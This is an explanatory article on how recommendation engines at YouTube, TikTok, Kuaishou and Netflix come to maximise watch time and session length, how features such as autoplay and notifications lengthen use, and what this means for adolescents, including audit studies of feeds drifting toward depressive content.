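# Session duration as a proxy objective in recommendation engines used by adolescents

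## What does a recommendation engine maximise, and why was time chosen?

A recommendation engine is software that chooses which items a person sees, and in what order, by predicting how that person will respond. Such engines fill the main feeds of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and the home page of Netflix. The companies that run them say they want to show people things of value. Because value is hard to measure, the engines maximise a proxy objective, which is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal that matters. For video, the proxy has often been some form of time.

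### Selecting and ranking

A large platform holds far more videos than an elaborate model could examine while a page loads. Most engines therefore use a fast, rough process to select candidates and a slower, more accurate model to rank them. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, gives figures for Explore, the part of Instagram where people browse for new posts. Retrieval gathers up to 1,500 photos and videos, partly by finding posts similar to those the user has engaged with. A small neural network cuts these to 100. A larger one then estimates how likely the user is to take actions such as liking or saving each post, and ranks the posts using those estimates.

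The stages vary between platforms. TikTok checks for videos that are too similar after ranking, such as those that use the same sound, and swaps them out. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes a final re-ranking step as standard in the industry, with diversity and advertising income among its aims. A single model can also replace the stages, although someone still has to decide what it should maximise. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that this happened at the streaming service Yandex Music, where the earlier chain had more than 15 candidate generators.

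The predictions are based on records of past behaviour. TikTok's records include the videos a person has watched, finished, liked or skipped. Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that the engine learns from over 80 billion such signals every day. Engagement is the usual word for any behaviour that a platform records and treats as a sign of interest, such as watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits.

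Many of the predictions on these lists concern time. On Explore, Meta predicts how long a user will watch a reel (a short video) and whether they will watch more than 95% of it. It also predicts whether someone who has started a chain of posts will view unusually many of them, with the threshold set at the 80th percentile of posts per session. This last prediction is more about the length of the visit than about any single post. Screen design can also make time more useful as a measure. *KuaiRand* (2022), which describes data from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, points out that when videos play automatically there is no click to record, so viewing time becomes an important sign of whether the user was satisfied.

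### One evening, several measurements

"Time" can refer to several measures. Watch time is the minutes a user spends on one item. Session duration is the minutes from opening an app to leaving it. Daily time spent is the total of the day's sessions. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, define retention as the rate at which users visit again, usually on the next day.

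Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses a video app from 16:30 to 16:50 and again in bed from 22:15 to 23:25. If she watches 30 seconds of a 40-second clip, her watch time for that clip is 30 seconds. Her two sessions last 20 and 70 minutes, so her daily time spent is 90 minutes and her average session is 45 minutes. Nine ten-minute visits would have produced the same daily total but an average session of ten minutes. If she opens the app on the school bus at 7:10 the next morning, she counts towards next-day retention, and she would have counted even if she had stopped watching at 22:20 the night before.

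Cai and colleagues, who work at Kuaishou, trained their engine to shorten the gap between the end of one session and the start of the next. The girl's overnight gap is 7 hours 45 minutes. If she had kept scrolling until 00:55 and caught the same bus, the gap would have been 6 hours 15 minutes, and the engine would have scored better on this measure, even if nobody at Kuaishou intended that.

The figures also move by different amounts in practice. *Coarse-to-fine Dynamic Uplift Modeling for Real-time Video Recommendation* (2024) reports an A/B test at Kuaishou, in which the company gave randomly chosen users a changed product and compared them with the rest. Watch time rose by 0.188%, time in the app by 0.135% and next-day retention by 0.034%. Companies act on differences this small when a service has hundreds of millions of users.

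### Why not maximise welfare?

User welfare means how well a person's life goes, judged by health and by the person's own considered view. A recommendation engine has almost no information about it. Whether 70 minutes of video did a teenager any good may show in class the next morning or in end-of-term marks, but the platform records neither. The teenager would not tell anyone about some of the effects. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes how platforms usually handle this problem, which is to infer what users want from what they do.

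Some platforms also ask users what they think. YouTube invites viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) mentions surveys as one input among many. But few people answer, so YouTube trains a model on the replies it gets to predict how everyone else would have replied. This prediction is based on far less data than is available for watch time. A rating given just after a video also can't reflect how the viewer feels the next morning.

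Even retention, which a company can log, is hard to learn from. The company finds out whether a user returned only hours or days later, and news events and weekends affect the result. Cai and colleagues add that it is hard to tell which of the many videos in a session brought the user back. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, faced the same difficulty at Pinterest, a site for collecting images, and looked for behaviour within a session that predicts a later return. One candidate was session length. They compared sessions above and below nine thresholds between 2 and 38 minutes, and at every threshold the users with longer sessions came back sooner; at 20 minutes the median difference was about 2.7 hours. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. People who are keen on Pinterest presumably stay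 longer and return sooner whatever the engine does.

They also found that how people engaged predicted their return better than how much they saw. Light browsing across many topics was associated with less later use after controlling for the number of items on screen. So engineers with purely commercial goals already have reasons to discount some kinds of session time. But they are still trying to predict whether people return to the app. Session behaviour is a proxy for retention, which is in turn a proxy for whether the visits were worth making.

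Longer visits also bring in more money. Most of these services are free and funded by advertising, and a longer visit has room for more ads. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) explains that more time on YouTube means more ads seen and more revenue. In an internal TikTok document obtained by the New York Times, the "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users. Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is* reports that the company had chosen two closely related measures to get there, retention and time spent. *What Makes TikTok Tick* adds that the company confirmed the document was genuine.

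Time spent can be a reasonable measure of value to users even though it also tracks revenue, just as a restaurant's count of returning customers can track both. But the link to revenue gives a company less reason to look for cases where time spent doesn't reflect value.

### YouTube drops the click

YouTube used other measures before it chose time. In its early years, it ranked videos by overall popularity. By 2011, when Goodrow took over search and recommendations, the team was using machine learning to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. But some of the videos people clicked on were misleading. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for footage of a Wimbledon match, clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise it, and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries several more and is disappointed each time. Each attempt adds a view, so the engine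 counts a failed search as a series of successes, and uploaders learn that misleading thumbnails attract views.

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced on 12 March that time watched would weigh more heavily from the following week and that engagement would replace clicks as the leading indicator. The company compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly flipped past it. Views fell by about 20% almost at once. Goodrow told Business Insider that the day was "terrifying". Some creators rang to say that the site must be broken. One of them had given up a job to make videos and could no longer see how to pay the mortgage.

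YouTube gave its fullest defence of the change that August, in a post that Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* credits to Eric Meyerson, the company's head of creator marketing communications. Some creators had been shortening their videos so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end. YouTube replied that this would not help them, because "we are actually optimizing for how a video contributes to a longer viewing session". The engine was to favour videos that led to more viewing afterwards, as well as those that were themselves watched for longer. In October the company extended the change to search.

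In the August post, YouTube also explains why longer sessions should be a good thing: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". In the same paragraph it mentions more revenue for its partners. It cites a rise in viewing time as evidence of success, but it had just begun to maximise viewing time, which would have risen whether or not anyone was happier.

Still, switching from clicks to watch time was probably a good fix. Clicks had been a fair guide to interest until an engine and thousands of uploaders began optimising for them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. Time was harder to fake, but Goodrow came to think it could mislead too. In his later account he wrote that "not all watchtime is equal", recalling nights when he had stayed up watching random videos.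 YouTube responded by using the star ratings to compute "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they rate at four or five stars.

### What time gets right

People mostly leave what bores them. A viewer who watches twenty minutes of match highlights but only a few seconds of commentary has shown a preference without having to fill in a form. Maximising watch time also doesn't always favour the trashiest material. Goodrow reports that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

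There is better evidence that personal recommendations match people with things they choose to watch, and much of it comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical model of two million American users choosing among some 7,000 titles to simulate cruder engines. In the simulations, recommending the same popular titles to everyone cut engagement by 12%, and returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier cut it by 4%. Engagement here means that a user plays anything on a given day. Putting a title in front of an average user accounted for only 6.8% of the difference in viewing between users who got a recommendation and average users who did not. The rest came from finding users who were already inclined to watch the title or were unusually responsive to seeing it.

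These are simulations, though the model's predictions agreed well with a separate randomised experiment. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix froze the engine for some of 8.5 million subscribers while the others received each improvement as it came out. The improved engine raised viewing hours by 0.37%. People finished more titles and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings, but the average title they played was no better liked, and on two of the measures it was slightly less liked. The researchers favour the interpretation that a better engine leads people to make a few extra, more marginal choices on top of the good ones.

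How much any of this is worth to the viewer remains open. Zielnicki and colleagues expressly decline to say, and Aridor and colleagues measure only viewing, completion and ratings. The value is hard to estimate partly because subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so there are no prices from which to infer it. Retailers do have prices, and *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which found that personal rankings brought customers substantial, though unevenly spread, gains over a plain bestseller list. Personalisation can therefore benefit people in at least one setting where the benefit could be measured. Both Netflix studies come from people whom Netflix employed or paid, and a subscription service for films and series is quite different from a free feed of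 short clips.

### Why adolescents are a special case

The argument for maximising time assumes that viewers can stop, and will stop once the next video is no longer worth watching. Adults often don't, and the assumption is weaker for adolescents because the ability to stop doing something pleasant for the sake of a later goal keeps developing through the teenage years and into the twenties. If a fifteen-year-old is still scrolling at 23:25, that is weaker evidence of what she would choose on reflection than the same behaviour would be in a forty-year-old.

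A teenager's mistakes also do more harm than an adult's. School starts at a fixed hour, so she can't make up for a late night by starting later, as some adults can. Twenty extra minutes at 11:30 p.m. reduce her sleep, but they add the same amount to total session time as twenty at 4:30 p.m., which might displace homework or nothing much.

A teenager's friends are on the same apps. If she logs off early or quits altogether, she misses their conversation as well as the videos, so part of the time she spends there is due to her friends and would be much the same with a worse feed. Some of that time may be the best part of her evening, but session duration doesn't distinguish it from the rest.

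## How does a ranking system learn to lengthen a session?

Engineers train a ranking model on millions of records of past viewing to predict how long a person would watch each candidate video. This alone only selects individual videos that people watch for a long time. Whole sessions get longer when engineers also count what viewers do after a video toward its score, or when they test changes on live users and keep those that increase total time.

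### Predicting minutes from clicks

Much of the later work on watch time starts from a method described in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016). YouTube's ranking network used a form of logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case a click. Ordinary logistic regression counts every click equally. YouTube weighted each click by how long the person went on to watch, so a ten-minute view counted ten times as much as a one-minute view. Each time a video was shown but not clicked, that record had a weight of one.

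The weighting turns a prediction about clicks into a rough prediction of minutes. Logistic regression estimates odds, which here means the total weight of the clicks divided by the total weight of the non-clicks. Suppose YouTube shows a thumbnail N times, k people click, and they watch for T minutes between them. The odds are T/(N − k). What YouTube wants to know is the average watch time per showing, T/N. If c is the share of people who click, k/N, then

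odds = (T/N) / (1 − c)

When few showings lead to a click, 1 − c is close to one, so the odds are close to the average watch time per showing. For example, with 1,000 showings, 20 clicks and 100 minutes of viewing, the odds are 100/980, or about 0.102, and the true average is 100/1,000, or 0.100 minutes.

The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common, and can put videos in the wrong order. Suppose 10% of people click on a tennis documentary and watch it for 10 minutes on average, while 50% click on a clip with a lurid thumbnail and watch for 1.9 minutes. The documentary averages 1.00 minute of watch time per showing and the clip 0.95. Their odds are 1.11 and 1.90, so a system that ranked by odds would put the clip first.

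The method fails completely in a full-screen feed. Videos start by themselves, so there are no non-clicks and the formula divides by zero. *SWaT* (2024) and *CREAD* (2024) both make this objection to using it for short video. Zhan, Pei and colleagues adapted it for Kuaishou in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) by treating a view as a "click" if it was longer than 60% of all views. The adapted model's average error in predicting watch time was more than twice that of a model that predicted it directly. But it was slightly better at putting pairs of videos in the right order, which is all a feed needs, and it raised total watch time by 0.184% in a live test.

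*Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (2023) replaces a single estimate of watch time with a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the viewer will stay past a given point, and accounts for how uncertain each prediction is.

### One score from several predictions

Ranking systems rarely use predicted watch time alone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the ranking system at one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. For each candidate video, the system predicts several responses, including how long the user will watch and whether they will like or share it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone.

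The weights can decide which clip ranks first. Suppose a model expects a viewer to watch clip A for 30 seconds with a 2% chance of a like, and clip B for 24 seconds with a 10% chance. If the company counts a like as worth 60 seconds, A scores 31.2 and B scores 30. If a like is worth 120 seconds, A scores 32.4 and B scores 36. Viewing data can't determine how many seconds a like is worth, so someone has to choose. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, the weights follow the company's business goals.

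### Long videos and duration bias

A ten-minute video has an advantage over a 30-second clip when a system ranks by watch time. A mildly bored viewer may still watch two minutes of it, which is longer than one full play of the clip. Zhan and colleagues found that over 11 months Kuaishou's engine showed long videos more and more often relative to short ones. The trend reinforces itself because videos that appear more often supply more of the training data. Weighted regression makes it worse by giving more weight to the longer views that long videos receive.

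To correct for this, they sorted videos into groups of similar length and replaced each watch time with its percentile within the group. Suppose a viewer watches 12 seconds of a 15-second clip, which is longer than 70% of views of similar clips, and 40 seconds of a five-minute video, which is longer than only 30% of views of five-minute videos. The 12-second view is then the better sign of interest. The model learns to predict these percentiles, and a last step converts each prediction back into seconds using the spread of watch times in that video's group.

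The number of groups matters too. Accuracy improved up to about 30 groups and then fell, because each group had too little data.

The corrected system converts its predictions back into seconds, so it still ranks a long video above a short one when the viewer is equally keen on both. Zhan and colleagues wanted to keep that effect, since the long video will collect more time. They were correcting a prediction error that was reducing watch time on Kuaishou. In a 24-hour test on 5% of users, more than 15 million people, the correction raised total watch time by 0.746%. The average improvement from a new algorithm at Kuaishou was about 0.1%.

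Video length is only one reason watch time misrepresents interest. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) separates this effect from "noisy watching", the time people spend on videos that don't interest them. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) also points out that recorded watch time can exceed a video's length if the platform logs repeated plays. A clip that loops after the viewer falls asleep would then count as a very long view, unless the company filtered it out.

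### From one video to a whole session

All these models predict how long a person will spend on one video. A simple calculation shows why the video with the longest predicted time may not produce the longest session.

Suppose every item lasts m minutes and the viewer continues after each one with probability p. She always sees the first item, then sees a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of items is 1 + p + p² + …, which equals 1/(1 − p), so the expected session length is m/(1 − p) minutes.

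| Length of each item | Chance of carrying on | Expected items | Expected session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 0.50 | 2 | 16 minutes |
| 0.5 minutes | 0.97 | 33.3 | 16.7 minutes |
| 0.5 minutes | 0.98 | 50 | 25 minutes |

An engine that maximised watch time per item would rank the half-minute clips last, because an eight-minute video collects 16 times as many minutes. An engine that maximised session duration would rank the clips higher. It would also favour even very small increases in p. Raising p from 0.97 to 0.98 means that one more viewer in a hundred continues after each clip, and it makes the expected session 50% longer.

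The result depends on the values chosen. If 60% of viewers carried on after each eight-minute video, the expected session would be 20 minutes, longer than with the clips at p = 0.97. The formula also treats p as constant, but p drops when a viewer reaches a deadline. A girl with 20 minutes before her bus will stop after 20 minutes whatever she is watching. In bed at 22:15 she has no such deadline, so the engine's effect on p can change the length of her session more.

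What the engine offers next can affect p. *WatchLens* (2026) reports a small study with 1,000 popular short videos from five categories. One group of participants got recommendations from the same category as the video they were watching, and the other got recommendations spread evenly over all five. The same-category group stayed longer on each video, watched more videos and less often stopped after one. Total watch time per session showed the largest relative difference. (The feed features that raise p directly, such as autoplay, belong to the next section.)

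### Crediting a video with what follows

Engineers can build a video's effect on later viewing into the training target with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from rewards that may arrive some time after the actions that led to them. Here the action is a recommendation, and the reward might be minutes watched. The value of a video is then the minutes spent watching it plus the expected minutes of viewing after it.

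Suppose a viewer who carries on will watch for another 20 minutes on average. An eight-minute video after which half of viewers leave adds an expected 8 + 0.5 × 20 = 18 minutes to the session. A half-minute clip after which 97% carry on adds 0.5 + 0.97 × 20 = 19.9 minutes. A system that ranks by session duration would therefore place the clip above the video, even though 19.4 of those 19.9 minutes are spent watching something else.

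Most systems also multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains that engineers recommending sets of videos choose this factor to reflect the expected or target length of a session. The factor has the same effect on the sum as p. With a factor of 0.97 per item, an endless series of equal rewards is worth about 33 times a single reward.

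*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system at YouTube. The system was one of several that selected candidates for the home page and for the panel beside each video. It used REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises the probability of an action in proportion to the reward that followed it, and added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. With a 10-hour window, a video a teenager watched at 16:30 could get some credit for her session at 22:15.

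The main difficulty was that the logs came from older versions of the engine. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which ten items were worth 1 to 10 points and the old system had mostly shown the worst ones. By their formula, a new system trained on those logs without correction would choose the best item less than 5% of the time. Their correction gives extra weight to choices that the new system is likely to make but the old one rarely made. In the simulation, the corrected system learned to choose the best item every time.

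On the live site, this correction produced no significant change in viewing time, but people watched 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that "users are indeed getting more enjoyment". They then adjusted the correction to account for YouTube showing many videos at once. Viewing time rose by 0.85% and the number of videos watched fell by 0.16%, which they also counted as an improvement. The two changes had quite different results, and neither result is direct evidence of enjoyment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that for the second change the company published only the figures for viewing time and number of videos, and nothing about how varied the recommendations were.

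These figures also don't measure how much time YouTube gained by crediting videos with later viewing. The old and new versions used the same long-term reward in every test, and the gains came from learning better from the logs.

A later YouTube experiment comes much closer to isolating the effect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), Ie, Jain and colleagues built a second version of the existing home-page ranker with the same inputs and network structure. They replaced its prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement and left the rest of the ranking score unchanged.

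Their method, SlateQ, is designed for a home page that offers a set of videos, or slate, from which a viewer may pick one. With around a hundred million videos, there are far too many possible slates to estimate a value for each. SlateQ instead estimates a value for each video, multiplies it by the chance that the viewer will pick that video from the slate, and adds up the results. To train the model, the team took pairs of consecutive visits to the home page. If someone clicked on a video at the first visit, the video's target value was the engagement it got plus the estimated value of the slate at the second visit. Because visits could be minutes or days apart, the team discounted the second slate's value by the time that had passed.

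The test ran for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's users. People who got the long-term version had significantly more engagement time per session than people who got the ordinary one. Ie and colleagues plot the gain but don't state its size in the text. The ordinary ranker was already a highly tuned commercial system, and changing what it predicted was enough to lengthen engagement further.

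Kuaishou also trained its recommendation system on return visits, as the previous section described. Cai and colleagues report that the company has long used the system across its app, with consistent gains in retention and daily users.

It is unclear how common reinforcement learning is outside the largest companies. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe it as promising but largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. That seems too cautious for YouTube and Kuaishou, which both report using it with real users, but it may well be right about the industry as a whole.

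Some recent results are still offline estimates. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trained a candidate selector to maximise the total reward of a session, using Yambda-5B, a large public set of music-streaming logs. Its estimated session rewards were higher than those of a system trained to predict the next item. The researchers also built a model of how users respond, so the system could simulate several continuations of a session before choosing, and this raised the estimated reward further without retraining. But the estimates depend on the simulated users behaving like real ones, and the researchers had not yet compared them with live tests on a short-video platform.

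### Staff as part of the optimiser

A company can lengthen sessions even if none of its models uses session duration as a training target. Staff propose a change, run an A/B test, and launch the change if the metrics they care about go up. Over hundreds of tests, this process optimises for whatever metrics staff use to decide on launches. If a team builds ten rankers that predict only likes and keeps the one that produces the longest sessions, it has selected for session duration, even if nobody knows why that ranker lengthens sessions.

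In YouTube's REINFORCE tests, the correction for showing many videos at once has a setting, K, which is roughly the expected number of videos shown together. Engineers choose K instead of having the model learn it. Chen and colleagues ran several values side by side for five days and compared viewing time. Lowering K from 16 to 1 reduced viewing time by 0.66%, and lowering it to 2 reduced it by 0.35%. Raising it to 32 made little difference. In a follow-up test, setting K to 8 increased viewing time by 0.15% compared with 16. They tested a cap on how much weight a single record could have in the same way, and loosening it reduced viewing time by 0.52%.

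Companies usually also check guardrail metrics, which a change may not worsen by more than a set amount. In the duration-bias test at Kuaishou, the equivalent metrics were likes, follows, shares and comments. Zhan and colleagues explain that these came second to watch time because someone can like videos on several apps, but each minute spent on one app is lost to its rivals. All four guardrails measure engagement, so a change that kept teenagers up an hour later would pass them as long as the teenagers kept liking, following, sharing and commenting at the usual rate.

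The total gain is hard to estimate. A hundred launches at 0.1% each would raise watch time by about 10% if every gain lasted and compounded, but some probably fade or overlap. The 60 days of improvements in the Netflix experiment, for instance, raised viewing hours by less than half a percent. At YouTube, each new version of the engine supplied the training data for the next test, so Chen and colleagues warn against comparing later results with the earlier system.

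Tests also tend to be short. The Kuaishou test lasted a day and the SlateQ test three weeks. Changes that take longer to appear, whether in users' habits or in the engine as it learns from them, have little influence on the decision to launch.

### The sleep reminder that raised night use

An experiment on the Chinese platform described by Luo and colleagues suggests how much a short test could miss. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the company ran a campaign against late-night use. It recruited 28 celebrities to record friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one of the videos, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user received in a day.

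The researchers followed 100,000 users each from the campaign and control groups. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder during the week, against 2% of the control group. The campaign group then spent 14.75% more time in the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. The difference in total use settled at around 1% and was no longer detectable after the sixth week. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

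Luo and colleagues think the campaign helped the engine learn who likes celebrity videos. An engine that seldom shows someone these videos collects little evidence about whether that person likes them, so a wrong guess can last indefinitely. The bonus put a celebrity video telling people to go to bed in front of users who wouldn't otherwise have seen a celebrity video. Some responded well, and the engine used those responses when it next updated its estimate of their tastes. By this account, responses to the bedtime message helped the engine learn which videos would keep those users up.

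Changes in the feeds fit this explanation. During the campaign week, the share of gaming videos in the campaign group's recommendations rose by 3.9% relative to the control group, and the share of anime rose by 2.2%, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. These shifts continued after the bonus ended. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video engine doesn't control, did not change, and neither did total use among people who never opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m.

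Random assignment makes it fairly safe to say that the campaign raised use. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers inferred the retraining from changes in the feeds. The platform also ranks content partly by time of day, so people who stayed up later for some other reason might have seen a different mix even if the engine had not changed. The theory predicts the largest response among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

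The effect is also surprisingly large. If the campaign worked only through the reminders, one short clip nearly doubled late-night use among people whom the bonus led to watch it. The sample came from the platform's users in general, so the result may not apply to teenagers.

Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately run campaigns like this to discover tastes their engines have missed. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the original aim of getting people to sleep.

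## Which shortcuts raise session time, and who found them?

A shortcut raises a proxy objective while leaving user welfare unchanged or lowering it. A company can lengthen sessions by finding videos that people are glad to have watched, but it can also take a shortcut, such as making it harder for them to notice that an hour has gone.

Designers built some of the best-known shortcuts, such as autoplay, by hand. A ranking model can learn others during training without anyone at the company having thought of them. Engineers who want to remove autoplay know where to find it, but they may not notice a shortcut stored in a model's millions of learned weights.

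### Removing the stopping points

Autoplay starts the next video automatically, so the viewer has to act to stop watching rather than to continue. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom of the page. Both are extended-use features, meaning parts of an interface that remove stopping points or prompt a return. Autoplay raises p in the formula from the previous section even though the videos are no better.

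Netflix autoplays the next episode after five seconds. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) recruited 76 American adults who watched at least three times a week and randomly assigned half of them to switch autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. The participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, so the researchers could compare each group's viewing with its previous six months. Relative to the control group, people without autoplay watched 21.0 fewer minutes a day, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. They took about 24 seconds longer between episodes, but the time between sessions showed no clear change.

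The daily figure is harder to interpret than the session result because both groups watched more than usual during the study, probably because they knew researchers would look at their viewing. The group without autoplay increased by less. Sessions stayed about the same length in the control group and got shorter in the other. Participants had averaged about 50 minutes a day beforehand, so 21 minutes is a surprisingly large effect for a five-second countdown, and with 38 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller. The study included no one under 18.

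Before the study, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Yet 62% disagreed with statements in favour of autoplay, although all of them had it turned on. Several used Netflix to fall asleep, in which case autoplay adds hours of viewing time after they have stopped watching.

YouTube measured autoplay on a far larger scale. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares internal documents from American lawsuits with the risk reports that companies file in the European Union. The internal documents show that YouTube launched autoplay in 2015 expecting more watch time. Desktop watch time rose by 8% at once and overall watch time by 4%. Executives called autoplay "the single most impactful launch in YouTube history".

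Ranking improvements usually raise viewing time much less than autoplay does. Chen and colleagues' largest gain at YouTube was below 1%, as was the gain Aridor and colleagues found at Netflix. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in year, company and method. Ranking gains can also accumulate over many launches, but a company can introduce autoplay only once.

Autoplay also works together with the recommendation engine, which chooses the video that autoplay starts. YouTube's research reportedly found that autoplay's share of watch time roughly doubled at night. In 2021 the company turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. But according to the plaintiffs' filings, staff described the switch for turning it back on as "very prominent", while YouTube's tools for managing screen time were harder to find.

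There is less evidence on infinite scroll by itself. TikTok users do have to swipe after each clip, and Schaffner and colleagues acknowledge that a swipe could count as a form of consent. But each swipe is a very small decision, and the feed never reaches an end that would prompt a larger one.

### Unpredictable rewards

In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues found that pigeons which got food after an unpredictable number of pecks kept pecking long after the food stopped. A feed of short clips rewards viewers in a similarly unpredictable way. Suppose a viewer loves one clip in five and can't predict which. After ten dull clips, the chance that the next one is good is still one in five, so a bad run gives her no new reason to leave. She may therefore watch a lot of video she doesn't enjoy.

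*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) quotes an internal document in which TikTok staff discuss how to get people into "flow", which they associate with losing one's sense of time. One of the means they list is "the variability of rewards (which is what makes the app so addictive)".

The remark became public through a report by an expert the plaintiffs hired, and the companies have not yet had a full chance to respond to such material. Nobody has published an experiment in which TikTok varied how predictable the quality of clips was and measured how long people stayed.

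The remark also doesn't establish that anyone at TikTok designed the variability. An engine that predicts imperfectly will produce a mix of hits and misses anyway, and engines also show some items with uncertain appeal to learn about a user's tastes. People did design the full-screen format, which hides the next clip until the viewer swipes, whereas a page of thumbnails would let her see if nothing on it was worth her time.

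### Prompting a return

Autoplay keeps people in a session, while notifications start new ones. An internal TikTok document describes the purpose of push notifications as "to encourage users to open the App more and stay longer". Chapman and Steinberg report that TikTok tests how well its notifications do this and apparently judged restrictions on notifications partly by how they affected core business metrics. The results of those tests are not public.

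Notifications can raise total time while lowering average session duration. The girl in the first section had sessions of 20 and 70 minutes, an average of 45. If a notification brings her back for a five-minute look in between, her daily total rises to 95 minutes and her average session falls to just under 32. A team targeting average session duration would count that as a loss, while a team targeting daily time or return visits would count it as a gain.

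She can also lose more than five minutes if the interruption comes during homework or after she has gone to bed. At Instagram, studies of the "success rate" of notifications found that minors were particularly responsive, and according to an internal presentation, a third of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. began with a notification. Since 2023 TikTok has restricted push notifications after 9 p.m. for users aged 13 to 15 and after 10 p.m. for those aged 16 and 17. It has no equivalent default for school hours.

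Snapchat, an app for disappearing messages, gives people further reasons to come back. A document on its Snap Score, a running total based largely on messages sent and received, says the aim was to make users "care about (if not become addictive to)" their scores. Snap internally called notifications "a powerful lever for growth and engagement". Its user research recommended that it consider letting people silence notifications during school hours, but a Snap employee testified that minors had no such option, as Chapman and Steinberg recount.

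People built these features and wrote down why, but a model may choose who gets which notification and when. TikTok says it aims to send "the right content at the right time," which requires a prediction about each user. A system that learns from which notifications people open could find the moments when a teenager is easiest to interrupt.

### Narrowing the feed

An engine can also raise watch time by showing people more of what kept them watching before. For most people that means topics like football or cookery, but a teenager in low spirits may get video after video about despair. Researchers have looked for this using simulated accounts, which they register with a child's age and run manually or with software.

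For *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), Amnesty International set up three TikTok accounts in France in July and August 2025, all registered as 13-year-olds. A researcher rewatched any video about sadness or mental health and skipped everything else. All three feeds contained sad videos within the first five minutes, before the accounts had signalled any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, nearly every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two accounts got videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third got them within three hours.

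The organisation then replayed parts of one of these viewing histories through 12 automated accounts. When sad or depressive videos that the account had rewatched made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the next recommendations were sad or depressive. When they made up 7.6%, the share was 16%. The feed responded less strongly to videos about self-harm and suicide. The highest combined share on any of these accounts was 21.4%, well below what the researcher saw in manual testing, partly because some of the original videos had since disappeared from TikTok.

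*Pervasive-by-design* (2025) reports far higher shares. It comes from the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity founded by the father of a girl who died by suicide, which used accounts of a fictional 15-year-old girl. CARE's *Tik Tok and Instagram accused of targeting children* (2025) gives the result as 97% of 300 Instagram videos and 96% of 242 TikTok videos. But Galvin (2025) notes in *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens* that the fictional girl had already engaged with content about suicide and self-harm. The figures therefore show what a feed can become for such a user and are weak evidence of what a typical teenager sees.

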